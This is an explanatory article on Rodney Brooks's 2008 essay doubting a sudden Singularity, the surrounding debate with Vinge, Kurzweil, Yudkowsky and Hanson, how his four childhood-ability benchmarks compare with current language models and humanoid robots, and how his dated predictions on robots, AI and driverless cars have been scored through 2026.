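# Rodney Brooks's "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot" and his skepticism about the Singularity

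## The 2008 essay and what it argued

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot", a four-page essay on the future of machine intelligence, in June 2008. It appeared in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, as part of a special issue on the Singularity. The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines smarter than humans improve themselves so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. Brooks believed that people would one day build machines with minds like their own, but he doubted that this would happen suddenly or soon. He expected that by then people would have built so much machinery into their own bodies that a war between humans and robots would have no clear sides.

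Brooks received his doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 1981 and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. According to *Rodney Brooks*, a short biography by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and then the larger laboratory that replaced it, from 1997 to 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was its chief technology officer until 2008.

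Much of the essay reflects Brooks's work on robots. In the early 1980s, roboticists usually gave a machine a detailed internal map and had it compute a plan before moving. This worked as long as the engineers controlled everything in the room. Baker (2008), in *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums*, credits Brooks with helping to turn the field in the late 1980s toward a biological model, in which a robot copes with changing surroundings on its own. His insect-like robots ran on simple behaviors that linked sensors fairly directly to legs. They led him to the view that intelligence needs a body that acts on the world and senses the forces that come back, an idea researchers call embodiment.

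Brooks's laboratory later built humanoid robots. One of them, Cog, had very little software, but when it heard a sound, its eyes flicked toward the source and its head followed. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks recalled that people then felt a human presence. He knew from his own laboratory how readily people credit a machine with more than it has.

### Three versions of the Singularity

The statistician I. J. Good gave the oldest version of the Singularity argument in 1965. runamock quotes the core of it in *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

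Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came to the idea of the Singularity when he found that he could not write plausible fiction about a future containing minds far more intelligent than his own. He compared that future to the inside of a black hole, which no outside observer can see. He first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982 and made the case for it in a 1993 essay. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog that covered one of his later talks, he expected the change to be sudden.

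The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that information technology improves exponentially, and he projected the trends forward to predict human-level AI before 2030 and a Singularity before 2050. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, stresses that in Kurzweil's picture the machines do not take over, because people add so much computer intelligence to themselves that they become the superintelligent machines. Critics often leave this part out.

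Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told an audience in 2007 that these were three separate schools of thought and that none required the others. A critic can therefore reject one and accept another. Brooks more or less did this, disagreeing much more fundamentally with Good's intelligence explosion than with Kurzweil.

### The 2007 summit

Yudkowsky was speaking at the second Singularity Summit, which his institute held in San Francisco on September 8 and 9, 2007. The institute existed to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. It promised 17 speakers in its announcement, which Long Now's *Singularity Summit* reprints. Bailey put the attendance at about 600. Brooks gave the opening keynote, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event".

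goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*, copied out long stretches of the talk. Brooks asked his listeners to think of the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloon in 1783 and tried to picture an age of flight. As Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, retells the point, those people had no grounds for worrying about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Hollywood, Brooks said, takes the present world and adds one new thing to it. But an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal. He drew attention to his own wording: he had said "when", not "if".

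Nor did he reject the exponential curves on which Kurzweil relies. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, wrote down a formula that Brooks showed for the storage in a $400 iPod:

storage = 10 gigabytes × 2^(year − 2003)

That gives about 10,000 gigabytes in 2013, enough by his reckoning for the Library of Congress, and about 1.3 million in 2020, enough for every film ever made. No iPod came near either figure. He applied the same reasoning to robots. In 1978, a robot cart steered itself across 20 meters in six hours. In 2005, Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles, covered the whole course in about the same time. Brooks concluded that the distance had doubled every two years. The arithmetic is sound, since thirteen or fourteen doublings turn 20 meters into roughly 200 kilometers. But two data points are consistent with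 many patterns of growth, so the example illustrates a trend but is weak evidence for it.

Corwin also reports that Brooks said an AI emerging by accident was about as plausible as someone accidentally building a 747 in the back yard, and suggested that people might not be clever enough to build an AGI. He finished by discussing brain implants. A news story that a blogger copied into *I think I saw this movie* (2007) quotes him as saying, "We and our world won't be us anymore."

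Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, expressed a similar view at the same summit. He said the Singularity was "a period, not a point", according to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blog report on the event. Norvig had searched research papers published since 1968 for those containing both "AI" and "unlike previous". He found claims of novelty throughout the period, and the recent ones did not stand out. He took this as a sign that no great discovery was close.

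### The special issue

Nine months later, *IEEE Spectrum* devoted most of an issue to the subject. The editors had invited about half a dozen outside contributors, most of whom had never publicly embraced or rejected the idea, according to the announcement in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008). The tone was still cool. In *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), Glenn Zorpette used the word "rapture" in introducing the issue, as did the science writer John Horgan in an article on how little neuroscientists know about how a brain produces a mind.

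In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) criticized the trend lines. He thought the changes in his own lifetime were smaller than those seen by his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the computer. In an example that bears directly on Brooks, he noted that people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface in 2002, and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts extrapolated that brain communication with computers would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration, and that nobody could remove that need without knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

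Richard Jones argued that the tiny repair robots of Singularity literature would break the laws of physics. The economist Robin Hanson warned that machines with only human-level intellect could put people out of work if they were cheap enough. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists who study consciousness, agreed with Brooks that a conscious machine is possible but disagreed with him about the role of the body. A dreaming person is conscious while cut off from the world, so in their view a conscious machine would not have to sense its surroundings or act on them, though they left open whether a mind needs such contact while it develops. Brooks's point was more about intelligence than consciousness, so the two positions are compatible, but he had hoped to achieve both in the same robot.

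### The argument of the essay

In the one-sentence abstract of *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) denies that powerful AI will come from a sudden technological "big bang" and describes it as already evolving in symbiosis with people. The full essay is behind a paywall, but Andy Ross, a writer on consciousness, put an abridgment online with the rest of the issue.

Brooks starts from the claim in his title, that a person is a machine, made of billions of biomolecules that interact according to the rules of physics and chemistry. If scientists learn the rules that govern the brain, engineers could in principle reproduce them in silicon and steel, and he expects the result to have real intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. His premise removes the objection that a mind needs some ingredient outside physics, but it leaves open whether anyone will learn the rules.

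The claim is also compatible with a doubt he raises later in the essay, that some essential part of intelligence may not lend itself to computation and may require a new conceptual framework. Not every machine is a computer, so a brain could be entirely a machine even if "computation" describes its workings poorly. Brooks returned to the question in a column from 2021 or 2022, listed in *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, on whether computation is the right way to think about cognition.

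Brooks then describes how believers in the Singularity expect an AGI to improve itself in a feedback loop until its understanding far exceeds anyone's, some time in the next two or three decades. They expect this to lead to either a utopia of uploaded minds or a war with the machines. Brooks grants that their arguments are plausible but says this does not make them certain. He expects machines to grow more intelligent generation by generation, starting from the mildly intelligent systems of 2008, at a pace set by ordinary economic and social forces. He strongly suspects that truly human-like machines will not exist before 2030.

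Brooks expects progress to be slow because AGI needs fundamental breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule, though he writes that faster computers have made many problems easier. He names four abilities that children acquire between the ages of two and eight, and says that a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. He presents these abilities as necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so even the 10-year estimate would not by itself have meant AGI by 2018. He again discusses his robotic insects and the lesson about bodies, and adds that he sees no reason why humanoid robots with agile legs and dexterous hands should not exist by the middle of the century.

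Partway through the essay, Brooks considers whether some kind of AGI already exists on Google's servers without anyone having noticed. At the 2007 summit he had asked Norvig whether the company had seen any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and in the essay Norvig replies that it had not. *Google and Continuous Improvement* gives a fuller and rather different answer. Norvig had expected Google to be an observer of the web, but was surprised to find that the two were evolving together, each responding to the other like players in a game. Both versions may be accurate, since this kind of interaction is an emergent property but not a mind. The exchange proves little in any case, because Norvig could only report what his engineers had noticed, and Brooks was imagining something they had missed. The idea also fits poorly with Brooks's example of the 747 in the back yard.

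Brooks concludes that people need not fear their machines, because they will build each new technology into their own heads and bodies and so stay a step ahead. He does not expect machines to take over from "us", because by then there will be no "us" separate from them. He argues that people have already begun to change from purely biological beings into mixtures of biology and technology, and that they will keep adding sensors and prosthetics. Robots will also acquire organic components, and people and robots may eventually share some parts. He thinks this merger will probably come before a standalone superhuman intelligence.

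This is the weakest inference in the essay. It requires implants to keep up with free-standing machines, even though only implants need surgery. Horgan's article in the same issue describes how, in 2008, electrodes were pushed through holes drilled in the skull, with a risk of infection and brain damage. The argument also treats humanity as a single group. If some people merge with their machines and others cannot afford to or do not want to, the second group is still an "us" that somebody could take over from.

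Brooks agrees with believers in the Singularity that human-level machines are possible and could be conscious. He also expects humans and machines to merge, as Kurzweil does. He disagrees with the believers about how fast this will happen, and with Good's line of thought about whether a superior machine intelligence would emerge separately from humanity and endanger it.

His claims vary a good deal in how far events can test them.

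| Claim in the essay | What would refute it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is unlikely before 2030 | A machine with the full range of human mental abilities and, on Brooks's terms, consciousness | By the end of 2029 |
| The four childhood abilities may take 10 years or 100 | Almost nothing, as the range is so wide; each ability is testable by itself | 2018 to 2108 |
| Humanoid robots could have agile legs and dexterous hands by mid-century | The absence of such robots | About 2050 |
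| Machines will improve gradually | A jump from modest to superhuman ability in a very short time | No date |
| The merger will come before any standalone superhuman intelligence | Such an intelligence, while most people still have no machine parts | No date |

The claim in the first row has the firmest date, but it is hard to check because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Even if a machine matched people at every task in 2029, Brooks could still say that was not what he meant. The claim in the last row gives no year, but it specifies the order of events, so one clear case would settle it.

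### Replies in 2008

Vinge had the last word in the issue. He had written in his 1993 essay that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, and he stood by that date, barring a catastrophe. Brooks had picked the same year but did not expect the Singularity by then.

Vinge named Brooks and responded to two of his points. He conceded that if computation is the wrong metaphor for what brains do, and researchers are profoundly mistaken about the nature of thought, that could stop the whole enterprise. But he thought the relevant research was much broader than formal computation, and he offered a test that doesn't depend on what thought is. He borrowed Hanson's picture of a continent of tasks that only humans can do. Machines had flooded so much of it by the end of the 1900s that only an archipelago remained, and Vinge asked whether any of the islands was safe. Machines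 could keep taking over these tasks without anyone having a correct theory of the mind.

Vinge also responded to Brooks's suggestion that the Singularity might happen without people noticing. He said this depended on which of five routes led to it: AI, computer interfaces that amplify human intelligence, direct biomedical improvement of the brain, humanity together with its networks and databases, or the mass of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. If people and the internet jointly became a superhuman being, there might be no explicit evidence of it, and the argument over whether it had happened could go on indefinitely. If the embedded processors became one, the world would be so strange that the change would be hard to deny. Brooks's gradualism seems to imply a long period in which machines are about as clever as people, but Vinge expected computers to match humans only briefly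 before surpassing them.

The blog post *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (June 21, 2008) criticized many of the issue's contributors for focusing their scorn on immortality, uploading and runaway AI, which its writer considered distractions from the deeper changes ahead.

In an online reply, the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted a ruder verdict, apparently Yudkowsky's, on the magazine's "sad little attempt at Singularity coverage". The quoted sentence does not mention Brooks, and it names one bright spot, a chart by Paul Wallich showing who believed what. Bostrom had doubts about the chart too, because it listed him as a true believer who expected the Singularity within 30 years, although it also correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance by 2033.

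Yudkowsky (2008) made his real case against gradualism that month in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, which was part of an argument with Hanson about growth rates and mentions neither Brooks nor the magazine. He treats both evolution and human intelligence as processes that search an enormous space of possibilities and hit very small targets, such as a working eye or a working car. In each case he separates the process from what it produces. Inventions accumulate faster and faster because science builds on science, he argues, but the brain doing the inventing has stayed the same since the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own code would change this, because each improvement would go into the system making the improvements. Past growth curves would then be a poor guide, because they all come from a time when the inventor's brain was not changing. He allows that a weak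 AI would get nowhere, just as a chimpanzee could not redesign its own brain. To the objection that each further gain might take exponentially more effort, he answers that evolution worked at a roughly constant rate on the line leading to humans and did not need exponentially more time for each step. He admits that all of this is reasoning by analogy.

This bears on the premise Brooks needs most. Economic and social forces can set the pace of machine intelligence as long as people do the designing, but in the abridged essay he names nothing that would keep people doing it. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky, posted the same day, gives the gradualist view some support. Hanson said his own estimates drew on what social scientists had long established about innovation, while Yudkowsky's rested on a new, untested theory.

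## Four childhood abilities, compared with today's machines

In the 2008 essay, Brooks named four abilities that any AGI would need: the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. He had been comparing robots with children for some years. *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, a 2005 profile by Spinney, presented two of these abilities as his career goals. A toddler recognizes a cup even if its size or shape changes, and a 6-year-old can tie her own shoelaces. Brooks told Spinney that robots had become fairly good at finding their way around, but that none of them really understood the objects they encountered outside the laboratory.

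Brooks described all four abilities at length in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* in July 2018. He called them crucial for an AGI but refused to define them by tests.

### Competence without a test

His reason was the distinction between performance and competence. Performance is success at a particular task, and competence is the general ability that the same success would imply in a person. A person who can beat a Go champion knows that Go is a game and that the opponent is a human being. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, had no notion of either. Brooks feared that engineers would learn to pass any test he published without building the ability behind it. He had seen this happen with the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Chatbots that were not at all intelligent eventually won contests based on it. He preferred to have well-informed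 people judge a machine after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age.

This makes the goals hard to game, but it also makes Brooks hard to refute, since he can dismiss any success as mere performance. Yet he once relied on a test himself, during a public talk. He invited a two-year-old girl onto the stage, held up a key she had never seen and asked her what it was. "A key," she said, with some scorn. One right answer was enough because the audience already knew what else two-year-olds can do. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new machine, so it is fair to require far more evidence for a machine's abilities than for a child's, though not an unlimited amount. Brooks does offer one condition that outsiders can check, which is that a robot should manage its task in an unfamiliar place with unfamiliar objects.

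### Seeing what a thing is for

According to Brooks, a two-year-old can tell what objects are for. She recognizes a chair even if it has an unusual number of legs or is only big enough for a doll, and she can look at a rock and decide to sit on it. She also learns from a single example, so after seeing one drawing of a giraffe, or one stuffed toy, she recognizes giraffes in photographs, films and zoos.

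The giraffe is a poor test for current models because their training data contain a huge number of giraffes. A fair test would use a newly invented animal. Testing whether a model understands what objects are for is easier, because a robot has to act on what it sees. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes a trial in which four leading general-purpose models controlled simulated robots. They outscored specialist robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

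Brooks could fairly object that the model could name the pot but had no working idea of what it was for. But the model succeeded after a few words of advice, so it could evidently find the handles and use them. It hadn't thought to use them without that advice, whereas a child needs no prompting to sit on a rock.

### Conversation

Brooks's description of a four-year-old's language is mostly about live conversation. Four-year-olds know when they are interrupting. In a group, they can tell from glances and tone that a remark is meant for them, without hearing their name. They understand whispering, singing and unfamiliar accents, and they can follow many minutes of conversation. He contrasted these abilities with those of the Amazon Echo and Google Home speakers of 2018.

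LLMs have since overtaken any four-year-old in written language. Brooks conceded in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that their proficiency exceeded anything people had expected to see soon. LLMs also surprised researchers by becoming fluent from text alone, because researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the world to use words well.

The fluency of LLMs is awkward for Brooks, who had concluded from his work on robots that intelligence needs embodiment. His work also stresses situatedness, which means responding directly to the world as it is now rather than to an abstract description of it. A factory arm that repeats one motion regardless of what is in front of it has a body but is not situated. An LLM trained only on text has no body and is not situated either, since it learned only from descriptions of the world. Either language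 needs less contact with the world than Brooks thought, or LLMs' fluent performance reflects less competence than people assume.

Brooks leans toward the second answer. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he writes that an LLM "gives something that sounds like an answer". In his view it has learned which words are likely to come next, not facts about the world. When he first used ChatGPT, for help adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, it gave him detailed instructions with function names that looked right but did not exist. He admits that coding assistants have since made real progress, which he credits to the mechanisms companies build around the models to keep them in check. His criticism is much weaker where something outside the model can reject a wrong answer, as a compiler does with code.

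However, written answers do not test the spoken half of the ability. A typed exchange has no interruptions, glances or third person in the room. A test closer to Brooks's description would measure whether a voice assistant at a table with several people could tell which remarks were meant for it.

### Understanding other people

By age eight, children can explain their own beliefs and desires, and they know that other people's may differ. Brooks illustrates this with the false-belief task. A child and another person see a toy elephant in box A, and then the other person leaves the room. The experimenter moves the elephant to box B and asks the child where the person will look for it on returning. A child who understands beliefs answers "box A".

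LLMs can often solve written versions of false-belief tasks. Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of his tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, misled the older GPT-3.5 with small changes, such as making the container transparent so that anyone could see what was inside. Both studies used models now several generations old. Ullman's concern about method remains more relevant than his particular examples, because psychologists have published the standard story so often that a model could complete it from memory.

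Brooks would want more than a correct answer in any case, because the eight-year-old he describes infers what strangers are trying to do and offers help before they ask. He expects machines to take a very long time to do this. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he repeats his forecast that no robot in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050, will understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. If he is right, neither an eight-year-old's understanding nor AGI as he defines it will arrive before then.

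### Hands

A six-year-old has usually judged whether an object will take one hand, two hands or her whole body before she picks it up, and she shapes her hand as she reaches. She can tie shoelaces, eat soft food with chopsticks, dress a doll and pick up a cat without hurting it. Brooks wrote that in 2018 no robot could do any of these things in a new place with new objects.

Companies such as Figure and Tesla now promise humanoid robots that will do human jobs. They train the robots largely on video of people using their hands. Tesla's workers, for example, wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts. In his September 2025 essay, Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such robots to replace human workers within decades.

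Brooks argues that video is the wrong data. Supporters of the method point out that networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write fluently from huge numbers of examples. Brooks replies that people had first put each kind of data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Image systems use a layered structure modeled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. LLMs start from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch.

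To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes an experiment from the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, though she could still see and could feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

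Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Developers usually train a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next movement. He suggests that people instead follow a plan of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. In January 2026 he said he was confident that both arguments would hold for the next ten years, but he was less sure of another, that learning might be the wrong approach altogether.

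Readers of the essay raised good objections. One noted that skeptics had also said LLMs lacked the right data for language, but admitted that no internet-sized store of data exists for dexterity. Another cited a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He told a third reader that he was ruling out only the plan to learn from ordinary color cameras, which narrows the argument a good deal. In May 2025, Brooks had written in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that some of the training data came from gloves that sometimes record forces. He also has a stake in the dispute, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who think humanoids will make those robots pointless.

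#### Results from 2026

In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that controls a humanoid's whole body, in Parada (2026), *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, a robot heard one instruction about putting a watering can in a bin, walked to a table and picked up the can. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's success rates for a humanoid with multi-fingered hands:

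| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two figures for the light bulb fit Brooks's argument well. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the threads, mostly by feel, while unscrewing it takes little more than a grip and a twist.

DeepMind released the next version on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks in the laboratory, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over an earlier baseline, depending on the task. Without the baseline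 figures, readers cannot tell how often the robots still fail.

In a trial of the same model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in containers, with 96 percent success. In January Brooks had complained that humanoid makers had shown no practical work. The trial is a real answer to that complaint, but it covers one job with rigid parts, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the speed of the line. A 4 percent failure rate would also be too high for most factories. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that even a robot that is right 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements.

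Brooks's September essay barely mentions another route to dexterity, in which a general-purpose language model can write the code that moves the robot without first being trained on thousands of hours of video of human hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of this approach on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, which comes close to Brooks's condition about unfamiliar surroundings.

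OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into the washing machine. Brooks said in 2018 that six-year-olds cannot play Chopin but can handle clothes, which is roughly the opposite of what the simulated robots could do.

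Tests on physical robots give lower scores but show rapid improvement. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115. But language models now hold the top two places in the company's overall index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Since September, the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 rival have doubled about every five weeks, compared with every five months before. If the faster pace continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of data are weak evidence for choosing between these forecasts, but even the slower pace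 would mean steady progress without the touch data that Brooks considers essential.

### Falling robots

Brooks also thinks humanoids that walk on two legs are dangerous. They balance using powerful motors, which correct each wobble with a burst of energy. If the robot falls anyway, its stiff legs still carry that energy and can seriously injure anyone they hit.

Small humanoids seem safe enough, but the danger grows quickly with size. If every length increases by a factor *s*, the mass increases by *s*³, so Brooks estimates that a robot twice as tall needs eight times the energy. For the fall itself this is too low. The energy released is mass times gravity times height, and the height doubles as well:

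energy of a fall ∝ *s*³ × *s* = *s*⁴

A robot twice as tall as another hits the ground with sixteen times the energy when it falls. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot. The usual emergency button doesn't help, because a balancing robot falls over when someone cuts its power. Manufacturers can make lighter robots, but these cannot hold up an elderly person. Factories can fence the robots off, as they already do with other machines, but that doesn't work in a home.

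### The dated robot predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks put dates on four robot abilities that depend on these problems. Most are "no earlier than" (NET) dates, so slow progress cannot refute them. One ability also has a BY date, the year by which he expected success. In July 2026 he reviewed the predictions and declared two of them correct 18 months early.

| Ability | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in July 2026 |
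|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Still open |
| Moving about almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet; product dates "in real danger" |
| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Correct; no reliable demonstration of even one task |
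| Carrying a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration NET 2025, deployment NET 2028 | Correct; no plausible demonstration |

Demonstrations since then have not disproved his verdicts on elder care and delivery. Sorting brackets in a factory is very different from lifting a person out of bed, and the watering-can robot did not have to carry a parcel up a stranger's front steps. The demonstrations come closest to challenging his verdict on homes. In the simulated trial, the robot reached its goal in every navigation attempt with every model, but Brooks's complaint was about company videos filmed in tidy sets with wide walkways and no people. He knows the problem well, as iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes.

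However, opinion among roboticists is moving away from him. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who three years ago would have said that robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime. Tan now expects them to be within five to ten years. Brooks also expects plenty of machines called humanoids by about 2040, but he thinks most will roll on wheels and many will have simple two-fingered grippers.

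## The dated predictions and how Brooks scores them

The four robot forecasts come from a longer list of predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight that Brooks (2018) published in *My Dated Predictions* on January 1, 2018. His theme was that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after somebody has shown that it works. He promised to review the list every January 1 until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, and by 2026 he had published eight annual reviews.

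Brooks made his dated predictions to calm people down. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) recalled that many people in 2018 feared that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs, or hoped that a refuge on Mars was about to open. Critics called him a pessimist, but he preferred "realist".

### Labels and colors

Each prediction has at least one date, labeled NET (no earlier than), BY, or NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Brooks uses NIML for anything he does not expect before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, giving a window. For example, Brooks expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031.

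Brooks colors each date once events settle it, following the rules in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). Green means accurate, red means too pessimistic and blue means too optimistic. A BY date turns green if the event happens in time and blue if it doesn't. A NET date turns green if the event hasn't happened when the year arrives, and red if it happened sooner. Brooks uses a paler blue for NET dates that were correct but now look far too hopeful. He gave that color to his prediction of a freeway lane open only to driverless cars (NET 2021), because nobody seemed to be working on one.

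In January 2025, Brooks (2025) added a fourth category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but differ from what companies promised, usually because people still do some of the work out of sight.

### The two reviews of 2026

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well", but that overall he had been a little too optimistic. That July he settled seven more dates early. He judged six correct, all of them "no earlier than" (NET) dates, including the two on elder care and parcel delivery by robots.

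- Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, NET 2028
- A city district without human drivers, NET 2027
- Electric cars at 30 percent of US sales, NET 2027
- Regular orbital flights for paying customers, NET 2027

Brooks missed on the seventh, having expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026. Virgin Galactic had not flown since June 2024, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon. Brooks counts 19 dates as still open, of which five are NIML and none is before 2030.

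The electric-car forecast shows that a NET date can be risky. In late 2022 electric cars made up 6 percent of US sales, and the number sold was growing by 68 percent a year. In January 2023 Brooks worked out what would happen if that continued:

6% × 1.68³ ≈ 28% of sales in 2025

One more year of such growth would have taken the share well past 30 percent in 2026 and proved Brooks too pessimistic, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent.

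### The AI dates, counted

The robotics and AI table has 14 rows, but several rows contain more than one date, so there are 20 dates to score. Brooks's rules and written comments give these totals as of July 2026:

| Label | Dates | Accurate | Too pessimistic | Too optimistic | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BY | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NET | 13 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| NIML | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "2025", with no label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
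| Total | 20 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The score of 11 out of 13 may be less impressive than it looks, because none of the four accurate BY dates concerns a specific thing that a machine can do. Three are about people noticing the limits of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). One of those, on "academic rumblings", is dated BY 2017, which had already passed when Brooks published the list. He noted at the time that it was already happening, so it was an observation rather than a forecast.

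Another prediction was that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Brooks marked it correct because some outlets, such as *The Economist*, had accepted that deep learning was oversold, which is a much weaker claim than that its era was over. The fourth prediction, about the "next big thing", is discussed below.

Brooks marked only one of his dates as too pessimistic. He had predicted that venture capitalists would realize no earlier than 2021 that a company needs more than deep learning to make money. Many realized it sooner, and he admitted that he had written the prediction out of frustration.

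### A taxi with no driver

In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose pickup and drop-off points, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He made the prediction the most important case in a new hemming-and-hawing category, introduced in the same post, rather than simply marking himself too pessimistic.

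His main objection is that Waymo's cars have human helpers. When a car can't work out how to proceed, it contacts remote staff. A Waymo spokesman told Hiltzik (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* columnist, that these workers only choose among possible paths and that the software always controls the car: "A human cannot tele-operate a Waymo vehicle." Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

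A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much the cars depend on this help. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a person a request to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for a reply blocked intersections.

That November, a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house while a nine-foot load was sticking out of the back of the truck. Brooks stood in the Waymo's way each time. It eventually turned around, and he assumes a remote worker told it to.

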